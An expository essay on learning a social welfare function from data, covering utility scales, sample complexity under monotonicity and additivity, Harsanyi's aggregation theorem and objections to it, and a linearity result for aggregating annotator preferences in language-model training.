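# Structural assumptions for learning a social utility function from data

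## The problem of learning a social utility function

A social utility function, which economists usually call a social welfare function, gives each outcome for a group a single score that depends on how well each member fares. People who set policy for many others may have such a function in mind but rarely write it down, and researchers in economics and computer science have asked whether it can be recovered from data. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of American health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing schools helped medically vulnerable people but arguably hurt students and parents. If the officials were roughly maximising some function of everybody's utility, their many decisions about schools, restaurants, gyms and masks are evidence of which function it was.

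Let u_i(x) be the individual utility of person i in outcome x, a number that measures how good x is for i or how strongly i prefers it. An outcome for n people yields a list of n such numbers, called the utility vector. The social utility function W turns this vector into one number, W(u_1, ..., u_n). W therefore gives two outcomes the same score if each person's utility is the same in both.

Suppose three people face two policies:

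| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 45 |
| Policy B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 64 |

The utilitarian rule, which adds up the utilities, ranks policy A first. Judging each policy by its worst-off person ranks B first, and so does multiplying the utilities, which economists call the Nash rule. If one policy were better for everybody, all three rules would rank it first. They differ in how much Ana's gain can make up for Chloe's loss, and this is the feature of W that a learner tries to learn.

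### What the utility numbers mean

The numbers in the table were assumed. The standard account of where such numbers come from is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns choices between prospects, which give chances of final outcomes. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, an introductory essay, gives the example of leaving home without an umbrella when rain and sunshine are equally likely. Suppose that a person can compare any two prospects, has no circular preferences, will accept a small enough risk of the worst outcome for a chance of the best, and does not reverse a preference between two prospects when both are mixed with the same third one. Then we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

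A person's preferences do not determine these numbers uniquely. Suppose Ana prefers a new clinic to a new road and a new road to no change, and is indifferent between the road for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the clinic and a 30% chance of no change. If we assign 1 to the clinic and 0 to no change, the road must get 0.7. If we assign 100 to the clinic and 20 to no change, the road must get 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. Both sets of numbers predict the same choices. In general, we can multiply a person's utilities by any positive number and add any constant without changing the preferences they represent, but no other change preserves those preferences over all prospects. Multiplying and adding in this way keeps the ratios between differences in utility the same. On both of Ana's scales, the difference between the road and the clinic is 30% of the difference between no change and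 the clinic.

Each person's utilities therefore have a free zero and a free unit. This is harmless when we study Ana alone, but it matters greatly when we combine her utilities with Chloe's. If we multiply Chloe's utilities in the table by ten, which changes none of her choices, the totals become 24 for policy A and 48 for policy B, so the sum now favours B. If we instead add ten to Chloe's original utilities, the sum still favours A because both totals rise equally, but the minimum becomes 5 under A and 4 under B, so it now favours A instead of B. Before we can apply W, we therefore have to fix the units, and for some rules the zeros as well, using something other than each person's own choices.

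### What a learner may have to work with

Data for this problem come in three forms, and they differ in how much of the work somebody has done beforehand.

In the most favorable case, the learner sees utility vectors and the welfare score a judge gave each one. Learning is then ordinary regression, which finds the W that best predicts the scores. Pardeshi and colleagues consider the need for scores a shortcoming, since few decision-makers could put a number on the welfare of a whole society.

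Learning from a judge's pairwise choices requires less information than learning from scores. The learner sees two utility vectors at a time and is told which one the judge preferred, possibly only on the basis of the judge's past decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues use data from an American nonprofit that distributes food to hundreds of organisations, where earlier researchers had estimated utilities for 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers, dispatchers and recipients. In both cases the utilities are inputs, so any mistake in their units carries over into the fitted W.

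Often there is no judge, nobody has measured any utilities, and the learner has only the choices that individuals make on their own behalf. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys one large application, in which companies train language models on the answers of annotators who pick the better of two responses. In another application, described in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked participants to compare the overall results that a system for allocating donor hearts might achieve, estimated a utility function for each participant, and averaged the functions. The data in such a study bear directly only on the u_i, not on W. The analyst supplies the rule for combining the u_i, in this case the average.

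Real choosers are not perfectly consistent, and the usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability of choosing a over b depend on the utility difference alone:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)))).

If two options have equal utility, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better option, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable or, equivalently, that minimise the sum of log(1 + exp(−(u(chosen) − u(rejected)))) over those choices. Pardeshi and colleagues also use logistic noise for a judge, with the judge's view of social welfare in place of one person's utility.

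Such a noise model makes the substantive assumption that people err at random, and more often when little is at stake. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people also err systematically, for instance by weighing losses more heavily than gains or by misjudging small probabilities. They cite a more serious result from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), that even a learner that favours simple explanations of behaviour cannot rule out that a person is consistently trying to frustrate their own preferences. Learning individual utilities therefore already requires assumptions, and moving to the group requires more, because, as Halpern and colleagues show, the rates at which a population chooses one option over another do not in general determine which option has the greater total welfare.

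### Counting the examples

Even if the utilities are known and have sensible units, it remains to ask how many examples are needed to learn W. Learning theory makes this question precise. In the simplest case, the judge only approves or rejects each policy, approving whenever W reaches some threshold, and examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. The sample complexity of a class of functions is the smallest number of examples from which a learner can, with high probability, find a function that is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of new cases, whatever the distribution and whichever function in the class is the true one. Success cannot be guaranteed because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) sets the required probability of success at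 two thirds.

The number of examples required depends mostly on the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of functions shatters a set of cases if, for every way of marking those cases "approve" or "reject", some function in the class produces exactly those marks. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the rules that approve a policy when Ana's utility alone reaches a threshold shatter any single case, since a low threshold approves it and a high one rejects it. They can't shatter a pair, because any threshold that approves a utility of 3, say, also approves a utility of 7, so their VC dimension is 1. On a shattered set, the answers to some cases carry no information about the others, which is why, for a fixed error ε, the number of examples required grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

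### Why monotonicity is too weak

Monotonicity is about the weakest assumption one could make about W. It means that W rises when someone gains and nobody loses. This rules out many functions but still leaves far too many.

For two people, the utility vectors (7, 3) and (3, 7) are each better for one person and worse for the other. Monotonicity therefore doesn't determine how they compare, and a monotone W could lead the judge to approve both, neither, or either one alone. An antichain is a set in which no vector is at least as good for everyone as another. As Blais and colleagues point out, monotone functions shatter a set exactly when it is an antichain, so their VC dimension is the size of the largest antichain. If utilities can take any value, the VC dimension is infinite even with only two people. The vectors (0, 100), (1, 99), and so on up to (100, 0) form an antichain of 101 vectors,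 and a finer grid gives an antichain as large as one likes.

A coarser scale helps less than one might hope. If each person's utility is either low or high, 20 people have 1,048,576 possible utility vectors. By Sperner's theorem, the largest antichain consists of the vectors in which exactly half the people are at the high level. There are 252 of these for 10 people, 184,756 for 20 and more than 155 million for 30. *Dedekind's problem in the hypergrid* (Falgas-Ravry, Raty and Tomon, 2023) uses the theorem to count monotone functions. Requiring W to increase strictly with every gain makes no difference, because one can add to any monotone rule a reward for each person at the high level that is too small to change any verdict.

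Now suppose the judge approves a policy when a weighted sum of utilities reaches a threshold. Blais and colleagues give the VC dimension of such rules as n + 1, which is 21 for 20 people. This allows weights of either sign, and requiring positive weights cannot increase it. Assuming a weighted sum, rather than only that more utility is better, reduces the data requirement from the order of 184,756 examples to the order of 21.

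The number is this large partly because the bound has to hold for any source of examples, even an artificial one that supplies only policies that benefit exactly ten people out of twenty. But conflicts over policy are often like this, with some people gaining at others' expense, and monotonicity doesn't help at all in such cases. Learning is easier if all the vectors are equally likely. For that case, *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (Tao, 2025) reports an upper bound by Lange and Vasilyan whose exponent grows roughly with the square root of the number of people, so the growth is still exponential but much slower.

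Letting the learner choose its questions does not solve the problem either. Tao shows that a learner that chooses which cases a human labels still needs on the order of w/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors, to come within a factor of 1 + ε of the fewest errors any monotone rule could make, where w is again the size of the largest antichain among the cases. Falgas-Ravry and colleagues note that the number of monotone yes-or-no functions is at least 2 to the power of the size of the largest antichain. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the candidates, so learning W's verdicts exactly for 20 people takes at least 184,756 answers, however the questions are chosen.

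Having the judge compare policies instead of approving them would not help either. If one of the 184,756 vectors serves as a reference, a monotone W can place each of the others above or below it, so the judge's comparisons would have to establish 184,755 separate facts.

A learner that generalises from a realistic number of examples must therefore have an inductive bias, an assumption that makes it favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. This assumption can rule out the correct function. For example, a judge who looks only at the worst-off person might reject the utility vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) but approve (1.5, 1.5). No weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce these verdicts, because (1.5, 1.5) lies halfway between the other two vectors, so any weighted sum that puts both of them below the threshold puts it below as well. Richer families of functions can avoid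 this failure. One such family is the power means, which include the average, the product and the minimum, and Pardeshi and colleagues prove that it is still learnable from a moderate number of examples.

### When individuals' own utilities are arbitrary

A lower bound by Zilberstein and colleagues shows that the u_i can be as much of a problem as W, even for someone who has already decided to add them up. In their setting, an outcome is a vector of scores on d objectives. For heart transplants, there are six objectives, including the average years of life gained per donor heart, the survival rate on the waiting list and the distance that hearts travel. Two people each have a utility that is either 0 or 1 and never falls when an outcome improves on some objective. The task is to find the outcome with the greatest total utility among all vectors of length one. Any procedure that succeeds with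 probability at least two thirds for every such pair of people needs, in the worst case, a number of bits that grows exponentially with d.

The proof uses the same antichain as before. It contains one outcome for each way of choosing half of the objectives, and that outcome does equally well on each chosen objective and scores zero on the rest. None of these outcomes is better than another on every objective, so a person with monotone utility may approve of any collection of them. Suppose two people each approve of an arbitrary collection. Their total utility reaches 2 only at an outcome in both collections, so anyone who can find the best outcome can also tell whether the collections overlap. Computer scientists have long known that two parties who each hold one collection cannot determine whether they overlap without exchanging a number of bits proportional to the number of possible members,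 which is again 184,756 for d = 20. An answer to a pairwise comparison ("the first", "the second" or "equally good") carries less than 1.6 bits, so the number of comparisons must also grow exponentially with d.

This theorem shows that adding utilities up does not by itself make the best outcome easy to find when the utilities can have any monotone shape. In the theorem, d is the number of objectives, not people, and the proof needs only two people. The rule for combining their utilities is given, so the theorem is not evidence about how hard it is to learn W from a judge. It concerns finding the exact best outcome in the worst case, for people whose utility jumps from 0 to 1 at isolated points. Totals in this construction can only be 0, 1 or 2, so it would also rule out any efficient method that guaranteed more than half of the greatest total. It does not apply to people whose utility changes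 smoothly, or to methods that usually do well.

If each person's utility is a weighted sum of the d objectives, Zilberstein and colleagues show that learning it to within an error ε takes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons, and existing algorithms come close to that. Their study needed about 40 comparisons per participant. None of the predictors based on language models that they tried was more accurate than the fitted linear utilities, even though some used the participants' written explanations. This is decent evidence for linearity with six objectives of this type, but weak evidence about anything else. According to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), which also assumes utilities linear in d known features, one query per person is enough to estimate the total welfare of an option, provided that the number of people is on the order of d/ε².

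Three assumptions about how individual utilities enter W could supply the structure that monotonicity lacks. Additivity is the assumption that W is a sum with one term per person, and it accounts for the drop from 184,756 to 21. A common scale is the assumption that a unit of Chloe's utility can be compared with a unit of Ana's. Without it, the weights in the sum are meaningless, because rescaling Chloe's utilities can undo them. A plain sum also doesn't limit how much one person can contribute, so a learner may assume that no individual can dominate the total.

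## Additivity across individuals

The word additivity can refer to three different claims, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others. Linearity is the most demanding. It means that W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + ... + w_n u_n.

Additivity proper requires only that W be a sum with one term per person, where the term can be any increasing function of that person's utility:

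W = g_1(u_1) + g_2(u_2) + ... + g_n(u_n).

Prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, is additive but not linear. A prioritarian might take the square root of each person's utility before adding. Raising someone's utility from 0 to 1 would then add 1 to the total, while raising it from 9 to 10 would add about 0.16. Finally, people sometimes use "additivity" to mean that each person's utility depends only on that person's own situation, such as their income or health. This assumption, which we can call self-regarding utility, is about the u_i, not W.

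If we only want to rank policies, it is enough that some increasing transformation of W is a sum. The Nash rule multiplies utilities, but its logarithm is log u_1 + ... + log u_n, and taking the logarithm does not change the ranking. The Nash rule is therefore additive but not linear, and so is every power mean with a finite p other than 1. The minimum is neither additive nor linear, because when Chloe is the worst off, a gain for Ana leaves it unchanged but would raise any sum of increasing terms.

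Whether utilities are self-regarding is a separate question from whether W is additive across individuals, as an example with envy shows. Suppose that Ana's utility is her income in thousands minus half the amount by which Ben out-earns her, and that Ben's utility is defined in the same way. If both earn 10, total utility is 20. Raising Ben's income to 14 lowers Ana's utility to 8 and brings the total to 22, a gain of 2. If Ana already earns 14, the same raise for Ben takes the total from 22 to 28, a gain of 6. The gain from Ben's raise depends on Ana's income, so W cannot be written as a sum with one term per income, even though it is the sum of the two utilities.

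If Ana cares about Ben, her utility might be her own income plus half of his. If Ben's utility is just his own income, a judge who weights their utilities equally would maximise Ana's income plus 1.5 times Ben's. This is still a weighted sum of incomes, but someone who fitted weights to incomes would wrongly conclude that the judge favours Ben.

In a note to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) explains that he speaks of the distribution of utility rather than income because a person's utility generally depends on other people's incomes too. A learner that receives utilities as inputs doesn't need to model envy and care, because the utilities already reflect them. If it receives only incomes or treatments, it has to make each u_i a function of everybody's situation, which is much harder to learn than a function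 of one person's.

### Why separability leads to a sum

A judge's ranking is separable if the comparison of two outcomes never depends on the utility levels of people whose utility is the same in both. Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman proved in the 1960s that if a ranking of utility vectors is complete, transitive, continuous and separable, and at least three people's utilities make a difference to it, then an additive function g_1(u_1) + ... + g_n(u_n) represents it, where u_i is person i's utility. The functions g_1, ..., g_n are unique except that we may multiply all of them by the same positive number and add a constant to each.

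*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for three people that shows why separability leads to additivity. The proof divides each person's utility scale into steps of equal value. Ana, Ben and Chloe start at utility 0, and we pick a small gain for Ana, say from 0 to 1. We then find the level b_1 such that raising Ben from 0 to b_1 is exactly as good as Ana's gain, then the level b_2 such that raising him from b_1 to b_2 is again as good as Ana's gain, and continue upwards. The levels b_1, b_2, b_3 need not be evenly spaced, but each step is worth the same to the judge. Separability guarantees that these levels stay the same when Chloe's utility changes. We can divide Chloe's scale in the same way, and then extend Ana's scale by using Ben's first step as the unit.

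We still have to show that a step is worth the same no matter who takes it and from where. Suppose Ben drops by one step and Ana rises from 0 to 1. These changes cancel out exactly, whatever Chloe's level. Now suppose Ana falls back to 0 and Chloe rises by one step. These changes also cancel out, whatever Ben's level. Ana is back where she started, Ben is one step lower, Chloe is one step higher, and the judge is indifferent between this outcome and the original. Because Ana's level is the same in both, separability implies that the judge would be indifferent at every level she might have. We can therefore move all the steps in any outcome onto a single person without changing the outcome's value, and the better of two outcomes is the one with more steps. The function g_i counts person i's steps, and a smaller first step makes the count more precise.

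The theorem requires three people because the argument needs Ana as a go-between. With only two, separability adds nothing to monotonicity, because when one person is unaffected, only one other remains. For example, suppose a rule adds the two utilities and then adds the lower one again. It gives 4 to both (0, 4) and (1, 2), and 13 to both (1, 11) and (5, 4). If some sum g(Ana) + h(Ben) represented this ranking, then g(0) + h(4) = g(1) + h(2) and g(1) + h(11) = g(5) + h(4). Adding the equations and cancelling gives g(0) + h(11) = g(5) + h(2), so (0, 11) and (5, 2) would have to tie, but the rule gives them 11 and 9. The rule violates what measurement theorists call the Thomsen condition. Gonzales constructs an example in which this condition fails although independence holds, with only two components that can be adjusted finely enough to offset changes in each other.

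The ruler also works only if we can combine any level for Ana with any level for Ben and Chloe. *The Separability Theorems* warns that the published proofs rest on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts, and free combination is an obvious assumption to doubt. If Ana is envious enough, there may be no possible world where she is content while Ben is far richer, in which case the judge has never had to evaluate one.

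For a learner, the theorem replaces one function of n variables with n functions of one variable, but this does not by itself make the number of examples needed finite. Consider again the 101 vectors (0, 100), (1, 99), ..., (100, 0). Let Ben's term be twice his utility, and let Ana's be twice hers plus an extra 1 at whichever levels we like. Both terms are increasing, and the total is 201 at the levels we chose and 200 at the others. With a threshold between 200 and 201, we can therefore approve any subset of the 101 vectors, as we can with monotone functions in general. The same is true of finer grids.

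Additivity helps a great deal if the scale is coarse. With 20 people and ten levels each, fixing the lowest level at zero leaves nine numbers per person to learn, or 180 in all, and the VC dimension is at most 181. With two levels each, every person's term is a single weight, so additivity and linearity coincide, which gives the earlier figure of 21. On a continuous scale, a learner needs either linearity or some limit on the shape of the g_i. The power means provide such a limit because a single number p fixes the shape for everyone.

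### Judgments that depend on the whole distribution

An egalitarian may reject separability outright. Suppose that a judge takes total utility and subtracts half the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person. She has to choose between giving 4 each to Ana and Ben and giving 3 to Ana and 6 to Ben, neither of which affects Chloe:

| | Chloe at 4 | Chloe at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana 4, Ben 4 | 12 | 16 |
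| Ana 3, Ben 6 | 11.5 | 16.5 |

The judge prefers the first option if Chloe is at 4, because it makes everyone equal, and the second if she is at 12, because both options then leave a large gap and the second has the greater total. No choice of g_1, g_2 and g_3 can reproduce both preferences, because Chloe's term is the same in both options and so cannot change their ranking. A prioritarian who adds square roots prefers the second option whatever Chloe's level. Rank-dependent rules, which weight people by their position from worst off to best off, violate separability as this judge does.

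Judgments against unequal utilities may come from our experience of sharing money and goods, where a further unit usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. A sum of utilities already favours equal sharing for that reason, so penalising inequality of utility as well might count the same consideration twice. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what utility function to give a powerful AI, makes this point in arguing against a separate term for equality. A judge may indeed read a table of utilities as if it listed money or goods. But some egalitarians understand the units and still object to unequal utilities, and this explanation doesn't account for their view.

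A better argument for separability is that it lets us disregard parts of the world that we know nothing about and cannot affect. Marcus Fleming, who proved a version of the theorem in 1952, made this argument about present-day Martians and people in the far future. Without separability, the egalitarian judge above would have to find out how well ancient Egyptians lived before she could settle a question of school funding. Harsanyi saw separability as an expression of individualism, since it makes the verdict depend only on those with something at stake. I find Fleming's argument hard to resist for Martians but much less compelling for Chloe, who lives in the same town and whose utility the judge knows.

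### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Separability says nothing about the shape of the g_i. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem reaches the stronger conclusion that W is linear, and it does so by considering choices between prospects whose outcomes are uncertain. It has three premises. Each individual's preferences between prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The judge's preferences satisfy them too. And if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, then so is the judge, a condition called Pareto indifference. As Mongin (1994) summarises the result, the judge's utility must then have the form

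W = a_1 u_1 + ... + a_n u_n + b,

where the u_i are utilities of the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern defined. Nothing so far prevents a negative weight. Harsanyi points out that ruling it out takes a further postulate, and the usual one is strong Pareto: if nobody prefers the second of two prospects and somebody prefers the first, the judge prefers the first.

A small example shows how the proof works. Ana and Ben each have a utility of 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. The judge's utility, W, is 0 when both get their worst outcome and 1 when both get their best. W is 0.4 when Ana gets her best and Ben gets his worst, and 0.6 when Ben gets his best and Ana gets her worst. A new bus route would give Ana a utility of 0.7 and Ben a utility of 0.5. The problem is to find W for the bus route.

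Compare two prospects. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both get the bus-route outcome or both get their worst. In the second, the toss decides which of them gets their bus-route outcome while the other gets their worst. Ana has the same chances in both prospects, 50% of 0.7 and 50% of 0, and Ben likewise has the same chances in both. Each is indifferent, so the judge must be too. Since she maximises expected utility, we can write

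0.5 W(0.7, 0.5) + 0.5 W(0, 0) = 0.5 W(0.7, 0) + 0.5 W(0, 0.5).

W(0, 0) is zero, so W(0.7, 0.5) = W(0.7, 0) + W(0, 0.5). When Ben is held at his worst, Ana is indifferent between 0.7 for certain and a 70% chance of her best outcome. Ben is unaffected, so the judge is indifferent too, and W(0.7, 0) = 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The same reasoning for Ben gives W(0, 0.5) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The bus route therefore gets 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58, which is 0.4 times Ana's utility plus 0.6 times Ben's.

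The theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be; they came from the judge. The proof also uses outcomes in which only one person benefits from the bus route. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that one can prove the theorem without assuming that such outcomes exist, but then the weights may not be unique. If Ana and Ben are neighbors and every policy gives Ana the same utility as Ben, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 yield the same W as equal weights, and no data could distinguish them.

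A judge who multiplies utilities has to give up one of the premises. If she takes the expected value of the product, the first prospect is worth 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 and the second is worth 0. Both people are indifferent between the two prospects, so this violates Pareto indifference. If she multiplies expected utilities instead, both prospects are worth 0.35 × 0.25, and Pareto indifference holds. But she then prefers a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) to getting either outcome for certain, which violates the axioms for her own preferences.

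### Doubts about the premises

Real people do not always choose as expected utility theory requires, even between simple gambles. Harsanyi therefore used the preferences they would have with full information and perfect logic. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, mention a reason why even sensible people may deviate from the theory: some decisions have to be made before a lottery is resolved. A young man waiting for the result of a military draft lottery must meanwhile decide whether to marry or begin a degree, so the uncertainty itself makes him worse off. Idealising preferences is reasonable in moral philosophy but awkward when learning from data, because the data contain only the choices people actually made. The theorem supports adding up the corrected utilities, so someone must first correct the utilities inferred from those choices.

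Peter Diamond's 1967 objection is directed at the judge's own preferences. Suppose there is one kidney, and Ana and Ben would benefit from it equally. A judge who weights them equally is indifferent between giving it to Ana, (1, 0), and giving it to Ben, (0, 1). The independence axiom requires that mixing two prospects with the same third one not change their ranking, so a coin toss between two equally good outcomes must be exactly as good as either. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

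According to Epstein and Segal, Harsanyi replied that attaching moral value to artificial randomisation leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Preferring the toss also raises a problem of consistency over time. Once the coin has landed in Ana's favour, the judge can again either give her the kidney or toss a coin, and if tossing was better before, it seems that the judge should toss again. A defender of the toss will answer that the situation has changed because Ben has now had his chance.

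John Broome, a philosopher who has developed many of Harsanyi's ideas, builds on this kind of answer. If losing out without a fair procedure wrongs Ben, then losing after a toss and losing without one are different outcomes for him and should have different utilities. If being passed over without a toss lowers the loser's utility by 0.1, giving the kidney directly to Ana yields a total of 0.9 and tossing a coin yields 1, so a judge who adds utilities prefers the toss. This preserves additivity, but the outcomes now have to include how the decision was made. It also risks making additivity empty, because with enough freedom in describing outcomes we could make almost any pattern of choices look like the maximisation of a sum. Broome's answer is convincing for a case like the kidney, where we can explain Ben's complaint without relying on the theorem.

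Epstein and Segal instead change the axioms. They drop independence for the judge and require that, whenever people disagree about which of two equally good prospects is better, she strictly prefer an even toss between them to either one. They also require that if two prospects are equally good, mixing them one-third to two-thirds is as good as mixing them two-thirds to one-third, and likewise for other proportions. Together with strong Pareto and continuity, these axioms imply that W is a quadratic function of expected utilities. For example, W = U_A + U_B + U_A U_B gives 1 for handing the kidney to Ana and 1.25 for the toss. A quadratic function for 20 people has up to 230 coefficients, so a judge who approves policies above a threshold has a VC dimension of at most 231. This is about eleven times the figure for a weighted sum but far below 184,756, so the amount of data needed stays manageable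 even after giving up linearity to accommodate Diamond.

*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak notions of fairness in chances contradict the independence axiom. This rules out many attempts to meet Diamond's objection with a milder concern for fair chances while keeping the axiom.

Pareto indifference causes trouble when people disagree about facts, although it looks like the most innocent of the premises. Suppose Ana and Ben are in a legal dispute, the winner would gain 10 and the loser would lose 12, and each is 80% sure of winning. Each expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 from going to court and prefers it to dropping the case, but the total will be −2 whoever wins. They agree only because they hold beliefs that cannot both be right. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, cites the argument that individuals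 deserve deference about their tastes but not about empirical matters. The usual reply is to restrict the theorem to cases where everyone accepts the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, likewise distinguish these cases from genuine uncertainty, to which Harsanyi's results do not carry over. Data on the choices people made for themselves are not restricted in this way, so a learner may mistake Ana's overconfidence for a strong interest in going to court.

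Egalitarians have their own reason to reject the premise. In the bus-route proof, one prospect guarantees that one person gets their worst outcome while the other does better, and the alternative ensures that they do well or badly together. Someone who dislikes inequality of outcomes will prefer the alternative even though Ana and Ben are indifferent. But if her preference is strict, she should still choose the alternative when it is made slightly worse for both of them, even though Ana and Ben would then both prefer the other prospect. Harsanyi thought that those who find the sum insufficiently egalitarian should openly reject the individualist premise instead of disputing the axioms of rational choice. He seems to me right about where the disagreement lies, though this does not show that the egalitarian is wrong to override a preference that Ana and Ben share.

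### Does the sum measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but question its relevance to utilitarianism. The u_i in the theorem represent how people rank gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up how well off people are, and the two may differ. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with none have a total of about 3.16. The sum of utilities favours the equal distribution, even though total well-being is 10 in both cases. Harsanyi's conclusion still holds, but the resulting view is prioritarian rather than utilitarian.

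The objection is correct, but the premises still require the judge's attitude to inequality to match the attitude to risk represented by the u_i. W will favour the worse off if people are cautious in gambling with their own well-being, and will be the utilitarian sum if they are neutral towards risk in well-being. One could therefore complete the case for utilitarianism by arguing that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it offers more expected well-being, a principle Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. This is hard to believe at first sight, because it implies that a fair double-or-nothing bet on one's whole well-being is no worse than keeping what one has.

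Greaves instead argues that the early utilitarians' notion of well-being had no precise scale for utility to disagree with. Everyone could tell that one life was better than another, but it was unclear what "twice as good" would mean. She compares this to asking whether one box is twice the size of another before anybody has decided whether size means height or volume. If she is right, defining differences in well-being by choices between gambles settles an open question, and Harsanyi cannot have confused utility with an existing scale of well-being, because there was none. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) also defend Harsanyi, but by adding an assumption. They start from someone who already ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of well-being and assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. The theorem then ranks outcomes by a weighted version of the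 original sum. This is because two sums that rank a rich enough set of outcomes alike can differ only in their unit and their zeros, so one cannot add up the square roots of the quantities in the other. A prioritarian will not accept the starting point, so the argument mainly reassures people who are already utilitarians.

The form of a learned social utility function should depend on how its inputs were measured, even though philosophers may disagree about which measure is well-being. Health economists, for example, sometimes use the time trade-off method, which assigns a state of health the number 1/k if living k years in that state is as good as living one year in a good state. These numbers need not be linear in the utilities inferred from choices between gambles. Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum of the inputs only if they come from choices under risk. For time trade-off numbers,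 it supports W = g_1(u_1) + ... + g_n(u_n), where the functions g_i may be nonlinear and have to be estimated.

### An argument from what choices can reveal

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive linearity without any premise about risk or ethics. They too study training language models on annotators' choices. They divide people into types that share a utility function, and assume that a person of type i chooses y_2 over y_1 with probability σ(u_i(y_2) − u_i(y_1)), where σ is a fixed increasing function such as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. The data determine the ranking given by an aggregation f of the u_i if every list of utility functions consistent with the choices leads to the same ranking. Under weak regularity conditions, this is possible only if f is affine, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant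 (Proposition 3.1).

The proof begins with what the data leave open. Adding a constant c_i to all of type i's utilities changes no difference between them, so it changes no choice probability. Even infinitely many choices therefore fix each u_i only up to a constant. If we write u for the vector of everybody's utilities and c for the vector of constants, the ranking by f(u + c) has to be the same for every c. Shirali and colleagues infer that there is a function ψ with

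f(u_2 + c) − f(u_1 + c) = ψ(u_2 − u_1)

for all vectors u_1, u_2 and c. Setting c = −u_1 gives f(u) = f(0) + ψ(u) for every u. Putting this back into the equation yields ψ(u + d) = ψ(u) + ψ(d), which is Cauchy's functional equation. If f is continuous or monotone, its only solutions are weighted sums.

Adding ten to Chloe's utilities, a change that her choices could not reveal, reversed how the two policies introduced at the start rank by minimum utility. It also reverses their ranking under the Nash rule, where policy A's score rises from 45 to 495 and policy B's from 64 to 224. Policy A still has the higher sum, by 3.

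One step in the proof relies on the false claim that an unchanged ranking implies unchanged differences. The function exp(u_1 + u_2) ranks options identically whatever constants we add to the utilities, but it isn't affine. An unchanged ranking does imply that f is an increasing transformation of a weighted sum. If two utility vectors are equally good, they remain so after we add the same constants to both, so the trades that leave the judge indifferent are the same everywhere. Half of a neutral trade must also be neutral, because if it were an improvement, the second half would be a further improvement and so the whole trade would be too. Trade-offs are therefore constant at every level and for trades of every size, which means the ranking is that of a weighted sum.

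The transformation makes no difference to ranking, but the original conclusion is correct for the training problem that Shirali and colleagues have in mind. That training rewards the model for a high f and penalises it for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The best model then gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the earlier version times exp(f/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Added constants leave these probabilities unchanged only if they change f by the same amount for every response, which is the equation that the proof requires.

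The proposition concerns what can be learned from the data, and it is not evidence that any judge's W is linear. Someone who cares most about the worst off can take it as a reason to collect other data, such as comparisons between one person's level and another's. The proposition also doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues choose the plain average on the ground that unequal weights would need a strong justification.

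Linearity also does not solve the earlier problem that pooled choice rates may not reveal which option has the greater total welfare. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. One type assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 4 to short, medium and long summaries, another assigns 4, 1 and 0, and the last assigns 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 4/3, while medium summaries have an average of 1. But if the choices are pooled without recording who made them, the medium summary beats each of the others about 50.3% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and a single utility function fitted to the pooled data ranks it first. They prove that no method can reliably identify the option with the highest average utility without information about the annotators, such as which choices came from the same person.

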